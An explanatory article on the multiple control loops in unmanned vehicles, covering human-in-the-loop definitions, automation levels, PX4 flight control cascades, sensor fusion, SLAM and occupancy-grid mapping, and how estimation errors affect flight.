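# Multiple control loops in unmanned vehicles, and whether one human can oversee them all

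## Control loops, and what it means for a human to be in one

An unmanned vehicle travels with no driver or pilot aboard. Aerial drones are the best-known kind, but there are also unmanned cars, boats, submarines and ground robots. Software does much of the work a driver or pilot would otherwise do, and it does many parts of it at once.

A farmer uses a small four-rotor drone to photograph a field. The farmer has drawn the field's edge on a tablet, and the drone flies back and forth over the field in parallel lines, forty meters up. In any one second, it corrects its tilt against the wind and steers toward the end of the current line. Its camera takes a picture whenever the drone has moved far enough, and each picture is added to a map of the field. A monitoring program compares the battery's remaining charge with the charge needed to fly home. Meanwhile, the farmer watches the drone's position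 on the tablet and can press a button to bring it back.

People who worry about machines acting on their own often ask for a "human in the loop." The drone runs several loops, so we can't say whether the farmer is in the loop until someone specifies which one.

### What a control loop is

A control loop is a repeating cycle that measures something, compares the measurement with a goal, chooses an action and measures again. For example, a drone holding its height might have a goal, which engineers call the setpoint, of r = 40 meters. If its barometer gives a measurement of y = 38.5 meters, the difference is e = r − y = 1.5 meters, so the software speeds up the rotors a little and measures again a moment later. This is a loop because the action changes the next measurement. A timer that fires a camera every two seconds is not a control loop, because it measures nothing that could change what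 it does.

A loop responds to the measured state of a process, which may differ from the true state. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), wrote X for the true state and Y for the measured state. If the barometer reads two meters too high, the height loop holds the drone at thirty-eight meters instead of forty and registers no error.

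When do two functions count as two loops, and not as two halves of one? A workable test is that each has its own measured quantity, its own goal and its own update rate (how many times a second it runs, in hertz), and that each can develop a fault while the other still does its own job correctly. Four functions of the survey drone pass:

| Function | What it measures | Goal | Rough update rate | If the fault is here |
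|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt control | Rotation and tilt of the airframe | The tilt needed to stay on course | Hundreds of times a second | The drone falls |
| Route following | Position over the ground | The next point on the route | Several times a second | The drone flies steadily the wrong way |
| Camera control | Distance since the last picture | Enough overlap between pictures | Every second or two | A good flight brings home a map with holes |
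| Health monitoring | Battery charge, motors, radio link | Enough charge to get home, all parts normal | About once a second | All goes well until the battery is empty |

One could cut finer than this. Tilt control, for instance, usually contains a separate and even faster loop for the speed of rotation.

### Inner and outer loops

The loops in the table depend on one another in a fixed order. Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) draw them as nested loops in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. The innermost loop, motion control, keeps the aircraft in stable flight. They call it the most critical loop because it has to obey the laws of aerodynamics whatever the mission. The next loop, navigation, gets the vehicle to its waypoints (the points that mark out a route) on time and keeps it out of no-fly zones. The outermost loop manages the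 mission and the payload, which is whatever the vehicle carries to do its job, such as a camera, a parcel or a missile. In this loop, a person or an automated system examines the sensor data and decides how to respond.

Health monitoring runs across all three control loops. Cummings and colleagues drew it as a dashed line because a human operator attends to it only now and then, and neglects it when busy. The dashed line reflects a limit of human attention, though, since a computer can check the battery every second without neglecting anything else.

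The order of the loops matters because an outer loop acts by setting targets for the loop inside it. Suppose the survey needs a picture from a certain spot. The mission loop passes that spot to the navigation loop, which works out a direction and a speed. The motion loop turns these into a tilt, and the tilt into rotor speeds. Only this last step has a physical effect. If motion control fails, the navigation software may keep computing correct headings, but the vehicle can't follow them. This is why, as Cummings and colleagues state, the outer loops fail when the inner ones do.

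An inner loop can, however, work well while an outer loop fails. A drone told to survey the wrong field will still fly steadily over it, so steady flight is no evidence that the mission is going well. The consequences of an inner-loop failure also depend on the vehicle. A car that loses its steering software may still be able to brake and stand still, but a four-rotor drone in the air has no such resting state.

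The 2007 diagram has no loop for mapping, which is hard to give one fixed place because its purpose varies. A drone over an open field locates itself by satellite, and its mission is to make the map the farmer is paying for. A similar drone in a mine, where no satellite signal reaches, has to build a map from its own sensors to work out where it is and where the walls are. Mapping then serves navigation, and a mistake in the map can cause a collision. A drone exploring a collapsed building for a rescue team uses one map for both the mission and navigation.

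Mapping is a control loop only when the map can change the flight, as when the drone flies back over a strip it missed because the map shows a gap there. On some flights, software stitches the farmer's pictures together after landing, so mapping is not a loop.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The usual definitions of the human's position come from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into three groups. A robot with a human in the loop selects targets and uses force only on a human command. A robot with a human on the loop does both by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. A robot with the human out of the loop does both without any human input.

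All of these definitions concern a single function, choosing a target and attacking it. They don't specify who or what keeps the aircraft level. But they can apply to any other loop, as long as it is clear which loop is meant. A human is in a loop if the loop cannot act without that person's input or approval, on the loop if it acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene, and out of the loop if it acts with no human able to intervene in time.

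The farmer occupies all three positions at once. The farmer is in the loop for starting the survey, which does not begin until they press start. They are on the navigation loop because they can press the return button. They are out of the tilt loop, which makes dozens of corrections before they could touch the screen.

Much depends on the words "in time." Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons also blurs the distinction. It has a separate term for a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system," but its broader term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

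Whether a human is in the loop depends on which loop is meant. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, describes Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy has carried on ships since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it searches, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit without human input, because a missile skimming the sea leaves two or three seconds to react. The human is therefore out of the loop for each shot. But a person decides when to switch the gun off, and so has the final say in that slower loop.

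Phalanx is also a counterexample to the claim by Cummings and colleagues, in their 2007 paper, that the mission loop calls for judgment and abstract reasoning that automation in general cannot supply. For a mission as narrow as shooting down whatever is flying at a ship, that claim was already too strong when they wrote it.

Saxton also identifies a meaning from machine learning, where the human in the loop labels training data or corrects a model's mistakes before the system goes into use. That person influences how a vehicle will behave but may not be watching when it flies. Saxton advises asking "which loop, and where in it?" whenever someone uses the phrase.

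### Supervising, approving and vetoing

The farmer's role over the whole flight is called supervisory control. A human intermittently gives a computer goals and receives reports, while the computer does the continuous control. Sheridan drew this as two connected loops. The human closes the upper loop through the computer, by sending commands and receiving reports, and the computer closes the lower loop through the vehicle. The supervisor's tasks are to plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, notice when it has failed or finished, intervene, and learn from experience. Of these tasks, only intervening may involve manual steering. Sheridan's scheme also allows one station to coordinate many automatic subsystems by dividing its time among them, typically over a link with delays or limited capacity.

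A supervisor can keep more or less power over an individual decision. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a set time. The difference matters when the human doesn't respond. If the drone proposes to refly a blurred strip while the farmer is indoors, it will hover and use up its battery if it needs consent, but under management by exception it will fly the strip once the time for a veto has passed.

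Both arrangements appear on a widely used scale of automation, which Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank proposed in 1978. The original has ten levels. Cummings and colleagues condensed them to six:

| Step | Original levels | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | The human makes every decision and takes every action, with no help from the computer |
| II | 2 | The computer lays out all the options |
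| III | 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| IV | 4–5 | The computer suggests one option and carries it out if the human approves (management by consent) |
| V | 6 | The computer suggests one option and carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time (management by exception) |
| VI | 7–10 | The computer decides and acts by itself |

Step VI merges four of the original levels because the human can take no action at any of them. The merger is reasonable for a single decision, but it hides a difference that matters to a supervisor. At level 7 the computer always reports its action to the human afterward, while at level 10 it ignores the human. If a drone reports a bad pass over a field, a farmer who could not stop that pass can still order another.

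### Several degrees of autonomy at once

The survey drone has no single step, and neither did the vehicles in the experiments that Cummings and colleagues reviewed. The reviewers rated each loop separately. In a 2005 study by Dixon and colleagues, one condition had motion control at step VI, navigation at IV and the mission at I. Another kept motion control at VI but had navigation at I and the mission at IV. The two conditions have the same average rating, but the operator has to run the mission without help in the first and work out the route without help in the second. The ratings are approximate, because the reviewers assigned them afterward to studies with other aims. Every team of researchers, however, had fully automated motion control.

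Marra and McNeil (2012), writing for lawmakers in *Understanding "The Loop"*, argued that it is too simple to say humans are in or out of the loop, "full stop," because machines "do not operate in a single loop." They used the cycle with which the Air Force pilot John Boyd explained dogfights: observe, orient, decide, act. A drone above a highway observes the traffic, orients itself by picking out speeding cars, decides whether to follow one, and acts. It repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times in a mission, and each loop may serve a different task. The drone may also be more independent at some stages than at others, for example if it finds the speeding car by itself and leaves the decision to a police officer. In Marra and McNeil's longer version, *Understanding "the Loop"* (2013), the question for regulators is which loop matters, which stages of it matter, and how much discretion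 the machine should have at those stages.

I think —

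## The flight loops: keeping a drone stable and on course

A drone's flight loops control its rotation, tilt, speed and position. A four-rotor drone, or quadcopter, needs several loops because it cannot push itself sideways. All its rotors push in the same direction, so it has to lean east to move east. It leans by running the rotors on its west side faster than the others. The uneven thrust changes the drone's rate of rotation, and the rotation changes its tilt. The tilt then accelerates the drone, which changes its speed and, in time, its position.

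The control software works through this chain in reverse, starting from where the drone should be and ending with a command for each motor. Suppose the farmer's survey drone runs PX4, an open-source autopilot that also works on planes, rovers and submarines. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show four loops for a quadcopter, arranged in a cascade where each loop's output determines the next loop's setpoint.

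### Two control laws

The simplest rule for turning an error into an action is the proportional law:

u = P · e

Here e = r − y is the error (the setpoint minus the measurement), P is a fixed number called the gain, and u is the output. PX4's position loop uses this law with a default gain of 0.95 (*Parameter Reference*), so it commands a drone one meter from its setpoint to fly toward it at 0.95 meters per second.

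The proportional law has a weakness in steady wind. To stay in place, the drone has to keep leaning into the wind, but the law produces a lean only while there is an error. The drone would therefore settle a little way downwind, where the error is just large enough to produce the right lean. The PID law (proportional, integral, derivative) adds two terms:

u = P · e + I · ∫e dt + D · de/dt

The integral ∫e dt is the error added up over time, de/dt is how fast the error is changing, and I and D are the gains on these two terms. The integral term keeps growing while any error remains, so it eventually supplies the whole lean and the error can fall to zero. When the error is shrinking fast, de/dt is negative, so the derivative term reduces the correction before the drone overshoots.

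PX4 uses the proportional law for position and tilt, and the PID law for velocity and rotation rate. In the rotation-rate loop, the derivative term uses only the measurement y. According to PX4's *Multicopter PID Tuning Guide (Manual/Advanced)*, this avoids "derivative kick," the jolt that a sudden setpoint change would otherwise cause by briefly making de/dt very large.

### One command down the cascade

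Now let the drone hover in still air, two meters west of the point it should hold. With the default gains, the first pass through the cascade goes like this:

| Stage | Rule | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position loop | Proportional, P = 0.95 | 2 m too far west | Fly east at 1.9 m/s |
| Velocity loop | PID, P = 1.8 | 1.9 m/s too slow | Accelerate east at 3.4 m/s² |
| Conversion | Geometry | 3.4 m/s² | Lean 19° east, with 6% more thrust |
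| Tilt loop | Proportional, P = 4 | 19° too upright | Rotate at 77° per second |
| Rotation-rate loop | PID, P = 0.15 | 77° per second too slow | Torque of 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| Mixer | Arithmetic | Torque and thrust | A command for each motor |

The two PID rows include only the proportional term, because the integral and derivative terms are zero when the drone starts from rest. The conversion finds the angle whose tangent is the sideways acceleration divided by gravity (3.4 / 9.8), and adds thrust because a leaning rotor pushes partly sideways. It is not a loop, because it uses no measurements. A real drone would start more gently than the table suggests, because PX4 smooths the tilt setpoint before the tilt loop acts on it.

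Most of the loops' outputs have limits. Without a speed limit, a drone a kilometer from its setpoint would get a command to fly at 950 meters per second. The default limits in PX4 are a speed of 12 meters per second, a lean of 45 degrees and a rotation rate of 220 degrees per second.

The drone also brakes without a separate instruction to do so. When it is one meter from its point, the velocity setpoint has fallen to 0.95 meters per second. If the drone is then flying at 1.5, the velocity error is negative and the drone leans back to the west. During a mission, PX4 moves the setpoints gradually along the route, so the loops seldom have to deal with a jump of two meters. (PX4 also includes a neural network that can replace the whole cascade, going from the position error to the motors in one module.)

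### Estimating the drone's state

The cascade needs the drone's position, speed and tilt, and no single sensor measures all three well. Gyroscopes measure rotation and accelerometers measure acceleration, both many times a second. Software can add up their readings to track the drone's movement, but it also adds up their small errors, and after a minute the calculated position may be far off. A satellite receiver doesn't drift in this way, but its positions are less frequent and arrive late. PX4 assumes a delay of 110 milliseconds unless the receiver's software supplies a better figure.

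PX4 combines the sensors with an extended Kalman filter, a program that alternates between predicting and correcting. It predicts the drone's state from the latest motion readings. When another measurement arrives, it moves the prediction part of the way toward it:

new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

The weight K depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. Suppose the filter predicts that the drone is 10 meters east of its starting point, and the satellite receiver measures 11 meters. If K is 0.2, the new estimate is 10.2 meters. A less accurate receiver would get a lower weight. The filter also estimates sensor errors, such as the slight rotation a gyroscope shows when the drone is still.

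The rotation-rate loop mostly bypasses this process. It takes its measurements from the gyroscope, after PX4 has subtracted the estimated fault and filtered out vibration.

### How often each loop runs, and why the inner ones are faster

In PX4, a module usually runs when new data reaches it rather than on a fixed schedule, so how often it runs depends on the sensors. Most drivers for the motion sensors take 1,000 samples a second and pass on combined readings 250 times a second, according to PX4, while the navigator, which manages the route, runs considerably slower. These figures vary with the hardware. PX4's *MC Filter Tuning & Control Latency* gives 8,000 samples a second as common for the raw sensor. An owner can also have the gyroscope readings passed on more often, although 2,000 times a second is near the limit for weaker processors.

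The separate control loops on a multirotor drone typically run at about 1,000 Hz for the motors' own speed, 250 Hz for rotation rate and 100 Hz for tilt, according to *Multirotor helicopter dynamics modelling and control* (Báča, 2024). A position loop with a velocity loop inside it can run at about 10 Hz.

An inner loop has to be faster than the outer loop because the outer loop's calculation relies on its setpoints taking effect quickly. If the drone tilts very slowly, it is still nearly level for the next few updates after the velocity loop commands a lean to the east, so the command stays in force. By the time the drone reaches the full lean, it no longer needs it and flies past its target point. It then overshoots in the other direction for the same reason.

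A simplified model shows how much faster the inner loop should be. Let the position loop command a velocity of a · e, and let the velocity loop accelerate the drone at b times the velocity error. The position error then follows the equation

e″ + b · e′ + a · b · e = 0

where e′ is the rate at which the error changes and e″ is the rate at which e′ changes. A drone starting from rest reaches its point without overshooting only if b is at least 4a, which means that the inner loop responds at least four times as fast as the outer one. If the two are equally fast, the drone overshoots by 16 percent of the starting error. If the inner loop is four times slower, the overshoot is 44 percent and the drone swings back and forth several times.

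PX4's default gains of 0.95 and 1.8 have a ratio of only about two. In this model, that ratio produces a small overshoot of 5 percent after a sudden jump in the setpoint, and changing the setpoint gradually reduces it further. The model's swings always die out, but a real drone's swings can grow if the extra delays from its filters and motors are long enough. Báča models the motor delay as a lag of about 30 milliseconds.

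Engineers call this arrangement separation of time scales. It depends on how fast each loop responds as well as how often it runs, since a loop with a very small gain responds slowly even when it runs at 250 Hz. The separation also lets engineers adjust the loops one at a time, starting with the innermost.

### What happens in a gust

Suppose the drone is holding its position when a gust from the west tips it eastward. The times and movements below are approximate, but the responses follow from the default gains.

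After about ten milliseconds, filtered gyroscope readings show the drone rotating at 60 degrees per second. The setpoint is close to zero, so the rotation-rate loop commands a torque of about 0.16 in the opposite direction. Most of the delay so far comes from the filter. The motors then take about 30 milliseconds more to complete roughly two-thirds of their speed change.

By now the drone is leaning four degrees east. The tilt loop commands a rotation of 16 degrees per second back toward level. The rotation-rate loop, which had been stopping the rotation, now reverses it.

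A few tenths of a second later, the drone is drifting east in the wind at half a meter per second. The velocity loop commands an acceleration of 0.9 meters per second squared to the west, which requires a lean of about five degrees. The tilt loop, which had been returning the drone to level, now leans it into the wind. Once the drone is 40 centimeters from its target point, the position loop adds a command to fly back at 0.38 meters per second.

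If the gust turns into a steady wind that would accelerate the drone at one meter per second squared, the proportional terms alone would leave it hovering about 60 centimeters downwind. Over the next few seconds, the integral term of the velocity loop builds up and brings the drone back over its point, where it stays, leaning about six degrees. The route never changes, and the farmer may notice only a wobble.

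### Where the pilot's stick enters

A pilot can also fly the drone by hand, with the sticks of a radio controller. The flight mode determines which setpoint the stick changes. These are PX4's main modes for a quadcopter, with the default values for a stick pushed all the way:

| Mode | What the stick sets | What the computer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Acro | Rotation rate, up to 100° per second | Rotation rate |
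| Stabilized | Tilt, up to 35° | Tilt and rotation rate |
| Altitude | Tilt, up to 35°; a second stick sets the climb, up to 3 m/s | Height, tilt and rotation rate |
| Position | Horizontal movement, up to 10 m/s | Speed, height, tilt and rotation rate, plus position when the stick is released |
| Mission | Nothing | All the flight loops, with position setpoints from the navigator |

Position mode has two versions. In the default, the stick sets an acceleration and the software simulates air drag, so holding the stick steady leads to a steady speed. In the other, the stick's position sets the velocity directly. During a mission, the stick gives no input to the cascade, but a pilot can still take over by changing the mode.

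The pilot's stick sets the target for one loop, and the pilot does the work of the loops outside it. In Stabilized mode, the pilot watches where the drone is drifting and chooses a tilt to correct it. This puts the pilot in the loop for horizontal speed and position, while the computer controls tilt and rotation rate. Acro mode gives the pilot the most direct control, but even there the computer compares the drone's rotation rate with its setpoint and adjusts the four motors. "Manual" flight of a quadcopter therefore leaves the fastest loops to the computer. A person could not take over the rotation-rate loop, because human reaction delay would make it unstable.

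The pilot's workload also depends on that loop. According to PX4, a well-tuned quadcopter in Acro mode keeps its tilt for tens of seconds without correction from the pilot. If the proportional gain is too low, the quadcopter drifts and the pilot has to correct it constantly.

Some vehicles need less automatic control. PX4's *Modules Reference* describes a manual mode for submarines that passes the pilot's commands straight to the actuators, and PX4's software for airships currently does the same. Buoyancy holds these vehicles up, and they turn slowly enough for a person to steer them without a rotation-rate loop.

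### How the flight loops fail

The loops can command more than the motors can deliver, a condition called saturation. To rotate the drone, the mixer adds the torque command to the thrust on one side and subtracts it on the other. In a simplified example with two motors, a thrust command of 10 percent and a torque command of 20 percent would require one motor to run at 30 percent and the other at −10 percent, which an ordinary rotor can't do. By default, PX4 reduces the torque command to 10 percent, so the motors run at 20 and 0 percent and the drone rotates more slowly than it should. With a setting called Airmode, PX4 raises the thrust instead, and the motors run at 40 and 0 percent. The drone then rotates as commanded but has more lift than the pilot or the height control commanded.

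Near full power, a drone may have to give up its position to keep its height. If T is its maximum thrust and V is the upward thrust it needs to hold its height, it can push sideways with at most √(T² − V²). A heavily loaded drone that needs 95 percent of its maximum thrust to stay up can therefore push sideways with at most about 31 percent of that maximum, and it drifts if the wind pushes harder.

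Saturation can also lead to integral windup. Suppose a strong wind carries the drone away for twenty seconds while the drone leans as far as it is allowed to. The integral term of the velocity loop keeps growing, although the drone can't lean any further. When the wind drops, the accumulated error takes time to cancel, so the drone flies back past its target position. Rotella's *PX4 Flight Controllers* describes the same kind of overshoot after a large change of setpoint. To counter this, PX4 stops adding to the integral while the output is at its limit and the error would push it further past that limit.

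Badly chosen gains make a drone oscillate. In the rotation-rate loop, too high a proportional gain causes fast oscillations and too high an integral gain causes slow ones. Too little derivative gain lets the drone overshoot, while too much amplifies sensor noise and can make the motors twitch and overheat. Bad tuning in one loop may also cause symptoms in another. For example, a drone may not hold still in Position mode because its rotation-rate loop is badly tuned, even if its position loop is fine.

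Delay limits how high the gains can be set, and according to PX4, even one millisecond can make a significant difference. The default gyroscope filter, which removes vibrations above roughly 30 Hz, adds about 8 milliseconds of delay. Raising the cutoff to 120 Hz reduces the delay to 1.9 milliseconds but lets more noise through to the motors. The right balance depends on the drone, and racing pilots usually accept more noise than owners of large drones do.

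Bad sensor data can cause the position loop to make wrong corrections, just as a faulty barometer does with the height loop. If a faulty satellite reading or an error in the drone's map shifts the estimated position five meters to the west, the position loop commands 4.75 meters per second to the east. A faulty gyroscope is more dangerous because the rotation-rate loop would correct a rotation that isn't happening, and could flip the drone over before the slower loops had any effect.

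### Planes and cars

A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving, because its wings carry it only while air flows over them. Its speed and height also affect each other. Raising the nose gains height but loses speed, and opening the throttle tends to increase both. PX4 handles this by controlling the aircraft's energy:

E = ½mV² + mgh

Here m is the mass, V the airspeed, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the height. The throttle controls the total energy, and the angle of the nose controls how that energy is divided between speed and height. A tilt loop and a rotation-rate loop run inside this one, as in a quadcopter, but they move control surfaces on the wings and tail. The same movement of a surface produces four times the torque at twice the airspeed, so the software moves the surfaces less when the aircraft flies faster.

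A driverless car rests on its wheels, so it needs no loop to hold it up. One loop controls its speed with the motor and brakes. Another compares its position with the planned path and sets a steering angle, which a faster loop in the steering motor carries out. Anti-lock braking releases and reapplies the brake on a slipping wheel several times a second, faster than a driver's foot could. It works the same way in ordinary cars, where the driver only presses the pedal.

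## The mapping loop, and how its errors reach the flight loops

A drone's flight loops can hold it over a point only if they have a good estimate of its position. Where there are no satellite signals, as in a mine or on Mars, the drone has to estimate its position from the ground, walls and objects its sensors detect. Flight and mapping then depend on each other, so an error in either can cause an error in the other.

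### Two uses for a map

The farmer's survey map is the product of the flight, so software can spend hours building it after landing. If two pictures don't fit together, the map will have a blurred patch and the farmer may have to fly again.

A live map, such as the one a drone needs in a mine, can be much cruder, but it has to show a wall before the drone reaches it.

Some flights need both. *FC-Vision* (2026) describes a quadcopter that scans structures with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The live map divides space into cubes ten centimeters wide, and the drone uses it to replan the next ten meters of its flight. The camera's pictures go into a separate 3D model of the structure, which is what the customer wants. The replanning has to keep the drone safe and the structure in view, because an object such as a tree may block the camera while leaving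 the drone a clear path.

### How SLAM works

To put a wall on the map, the drone needs to know where it was when it measured the wall. To know where it was, it needs a map. Simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM, estimates both together. In the notation of Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, the aim is to find

p(xₜ, m | z₁:ₜ, u₁:ₜ)

This is the probability of each combination of current state xₜ (which includes position) and map m, given all sensor measurements z and control commands u so far.

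Suppose a drone with two cameras is flying through a mine. Each camera takes a picture, and the software picks out features it could find again, such as the corner of a beam. Inertial sensors record how the drone has rotated and accelerated since the last pictures.

The software then matches the new features to old ones, which is hard because one beam looks much like another. To remove bad matches, the software can work out a movement from a few matches and count how many of the others agree with it. If forty features have shifted to the left and three to the right, the three are probably mistakes. Gammelli and colleagues call matching the most fragile part of many SLAM systems. A wrong match can pull the whole estimate in one direction, and more data of the same kind won't average out the error.

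The software uses the remaining matches to estimate how the drone has moved. *Full Stack Navigation, Mapping, and Planning for the Lunar Autonomy Challenge* (2026) explains how a moon rover does this ten times a second with a pair of cameras. The difference between the left and right images gives each feature's distance, and so its position in three dimensions. The software then looks for the camera movement that would put those points where they appear in the next image. A single camera alone can't measure how far it has moved, because a short move past a nearby wall looks the same as a long move past a distant one. With a lidar, the software shifts and rotates the new scan until it lines up with an earlier one.

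The drone adds this movement to its previous position and puts the new features on the map. If the estimated position is thirty centimeters off, the new features will be too. The next position estimate relies partly on those features, so the errors accumulate, which engineers call drift.

### Returning to a known place

A drone can remove much of its drift by recognizing a place it has been before. Engineers call this "loop closure" because the drone's path forms a loop. The term is unrelated to closing a control loop, which means feeding measurements back to a controller. For example, someone who walks around a mine with a handheld scanner can have loop closures without any control loop.

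The software usually stores a compact description of each place it maps. It compares the current view with these descriptions, picks a few candidates and checks whether the geometry of each fits the view. If a candidate fits, the software corrects its estimate of the whole path, including parts the drone flew long ago.

For example, the drone flies around four tunnels that form a square. It recognizes the entrance, but its estimated position is two meters east of the entrance. The four legs of the path must therefore contain two meters of error between them. If cᵢ is the correction to leg i and σᵢ is the uncertainty of that leg, the software minimizes

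c₁²/σ₁² + c₂²/σ₂² + c₃²/σ₃² + c₄²/σ₄²

while requiring the corrections to add up to two meters west. If all the legs are equally uncertain, each moves by half a meter. If the fourth tunnel was dusty and its leg is twice as uncertain as the others, that leg takes 1.14 meters of the correction and the others take 0.29 meters each. (Real systems do this in three dimensions, with rotations, and for thousands of positions.)

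The map has to change along with the path. One of the systems in *Exploration Without Global Consistency Using Local Volume Consolidation* (2019) recalculated the path every time it recognized a place, then redid all its map updates from the corrected positions. *Efficient Submap-Based Autonomous MAV Exploration Using Visual-Inertial SLAM* describes dividing the map into pieces and moving them relative to one another, which takes less computation.

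Many early SLAM systems estimated the drone's current position and the position of every landmark together, without revising the earlier path. They used the extended Kalman filter, which PX4 uses to combine its sensor readings. The filter tracks how each estimated quantity depends on every other. On a flat map with N landmarks, that takes a table of (3 + 2N)² numbers, or about 41,000 for a hundred landmarks and four million for a thousand. Large maps required too much computation, which is one reason most current systems store the path as a chain of positions and adjust the chain.

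A false loop closure can do more harm than the drift. If two tunnels look alike and the software takes them for the same one, it will distort the map to make them coincide. According to Gammelli and colleagues, designers therefore often make their systems cautious, and as a result the systems miss some real loop closures.

### One cell of an occupancy grid

A list of features helps a drone find its position, but it doesn't establish that the space between the features is empty. For that, many drones use an occupancy grid, which *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026) traces to work by Elfes in 1989. The grid divides space into cells and stores a probability p that each cell contains an obstacle. Most software stores this probability as log-odds:

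L = ln(p / (1 − p))

L is zero when p is 0.5, positive when the cell is probably occupied and negative when it is probably free. The advantage is that each new measurement requires only an addition:

new L = old L + ln(q / (1 − q))

Here q is the probability of an obstacle that the new measurement would suggest by itself. When a laser pulse bounces off something, the cell where it stopped gets a hit, and every cell it passed through gets a miss. Suppose that q is 0.7 for a hit and 0.4 for a miss, so a hit adds 0.85 and a miss subtracts 0.41. One cell might then develop like this:

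| Measurement | Change in L | New L | Probability of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hit | +0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Hit | +0.85 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| Miss | −0.41 | 1.29 | 0.78 |
| Hit | +0.85 | 2.14 | 0.89 |

One stray miss lowers the probability without erasing the obstacle. But without a limit on L, a cell with many hits would be slow to change. A hundred scans of a parked van would raise L to 85, and after the van drove off, it would take 209 misses to bring the probability below one half. At ten scans a second, the vehicle would keep avoiding the empty space for 21 seconds. Software therefore limits L. With the limits in *A Statistical Update of Grid Representations from Range Sensors* (2018), which keep the probability between 0.12 and 0.97, nine misses are enough to bring it below one half.

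A planner also needs to distinguish free cells from cells the drone hasn't measured. *ROG-Map* (Ren, Cai and colleagues, 2023) labels a grid cell occupied if L is above one threshold, free if L is below another, and unknown in between. It then marks the neighbors of every occupied cell as blocked, to allow for the drone's size. With cells five centimeters wide, a quadcopter using this grid avoided nets of wire three millimeters thick.

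A drone must treat unknown cells in its map as either blocked, which slows it down, or free, which risks a collision. *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (2025) describes a lidar drone from the University of Hong Kong that plans two paths in every cycle. One may pass through unknown space, and the other is a safe backup that stays in space the drone has already found to be free. The drone flew at over 20 meters per second in places it had no map of.

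### When the map decides where to fly

So far, the map has only described the drone's surroundings. In exploration, the map also determines where the drone goes, which makes mapping a control loop too. The goal is to leave no reachable gaps in the map. The software measures how much is still unknown and sends the drone to a place from which it can see into a gap. The new measurements change the map, and the cycle starts again.

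The rescue team's drone maps the collapsed building as free cells where it has looked and unknown cells where it hasn't. The border between the two is called a frontier. For example, a doorway that the drone has passed but not looked through is a frontier. The submap system described above collects the frontiers from all its submaps and tries out possible viewpoints to find a good one to visit next. A planner of this kind typically estimates how much unknown space the drone would see from each viewpoint and weighs that against the travel time.

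The team may not have picked any of the points on the drone's route. To find out why it turned left, they would need to look at the map, and an error in the map can change the search. For instance, if thick smoke registers as a wall, the frontier at a doorway disappears, and the drone may finish its search without entering the room beyond.

Exploration also needs a longer record than obstacle avoidance does. Ren and colleagues' grid covers a 30-by-30-meter area that moves with the drone, and it erases whatever falls outside that area. This saves memory and doesn't matter for avoiding the next tree. But Ren and colleagues point out that the grid is unsuitable for exploration, because places the drone has already searched would become unknown again.

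### How fast the parts run

Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates for a quadcopter. Software that detects objects in camera images runs at about 30 Hz, a 3D map updates at about 2 Hz, the planner runs at about 10 Hz and the flight controller at about 200 Hz. Each part uses the latest output it has from the others, so the flight controller may complete a hundred cycles on one version of the map.

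Loop rates in recent drones differ a lot from these figures and from one another. In *SwordRiding* (2025), the lidar software delivers scans at 20 Hz and position estimates at 100 Hz, while the planner revises the route every 0.2 seconds. The drone in *LOONG* (2026) replans its path at 100 Hz, and all the computation for one step takes less than ten milliseconds. *TransNav* (2026) replaces the separate mapping and planning steps with a neural network that turns lidar data into flight commands at 100 Hz, taking about five milliseconds for each command. Its lidar takes a tenth of a second to complete a scan, so the software adds each part of the scan as it arrives. The network gets an update every ten milliseconds, but most of the data in each update is slightly old.

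Faster processing shortens the time between seeing an obstacle and avoiding it, but it does not make the position estimate correct.

### How a map error becomes a flight error

A wrong position estimate misleads the position loop just as the faulty barometer misled the height loop. With a setpoint r, a true position x and an estimate that is wrong by b, the loop moves the drone until r − (x + b) is zero, so the drone comes to rest at

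x = r − b

The drone then hovers steadily in the wrong place, and the position loop cannot detect b because it never receives x by itself.

The speed at which the estimate changes also matters. Gaona, Perez-Saura and colleagues (2026), in *Flight-Ready LiDAR-Inertial Odometry for Embedded Drone Platforms*, started from lidar software that produced a position only ten times a second. A drone flying at two meters per second would cover twenty centimeters between positions, which they considered unsafe for close control. They filled the gaps with the inertial sensor, which delivers a reading every five milliseconds:

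p(t) = pₐ + vₐ · Δt + ½ · a · Δt²

Here pₐ and vₐ are the position and velocity at the last lidar correction, a is the measured acceleration and Δt is the time since that correction. The flight controller now gets a position 200 times a second, although the lidar corrects it only ten times a second.

To simulate a lidar failure, they deleted 1.5 seconds of lidar data from a recorded flight. The original software repeated its last position estimate until the data returned. The new version kept updating its estimate from inertial readings. That estimate drifted smoothly by about 49 centimeters, then returned to the true position with the next lidar correction. No drone flew on the interrupted data, so the test doesn't show how one would have behaved, but a smooth drift is much easier for the flight loops to handle than a frozen position followed by a jump.

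It is also harder to notice, and it grows quickly. If a constant error in the measured acceleration caused all of the drift, that error would be about 0.44 meters per second squared, roughly what a 2.5-degree error in the estimated tilt would produce. After five seconds without lidar, the same acceleration error would put the drone more than five meters off.

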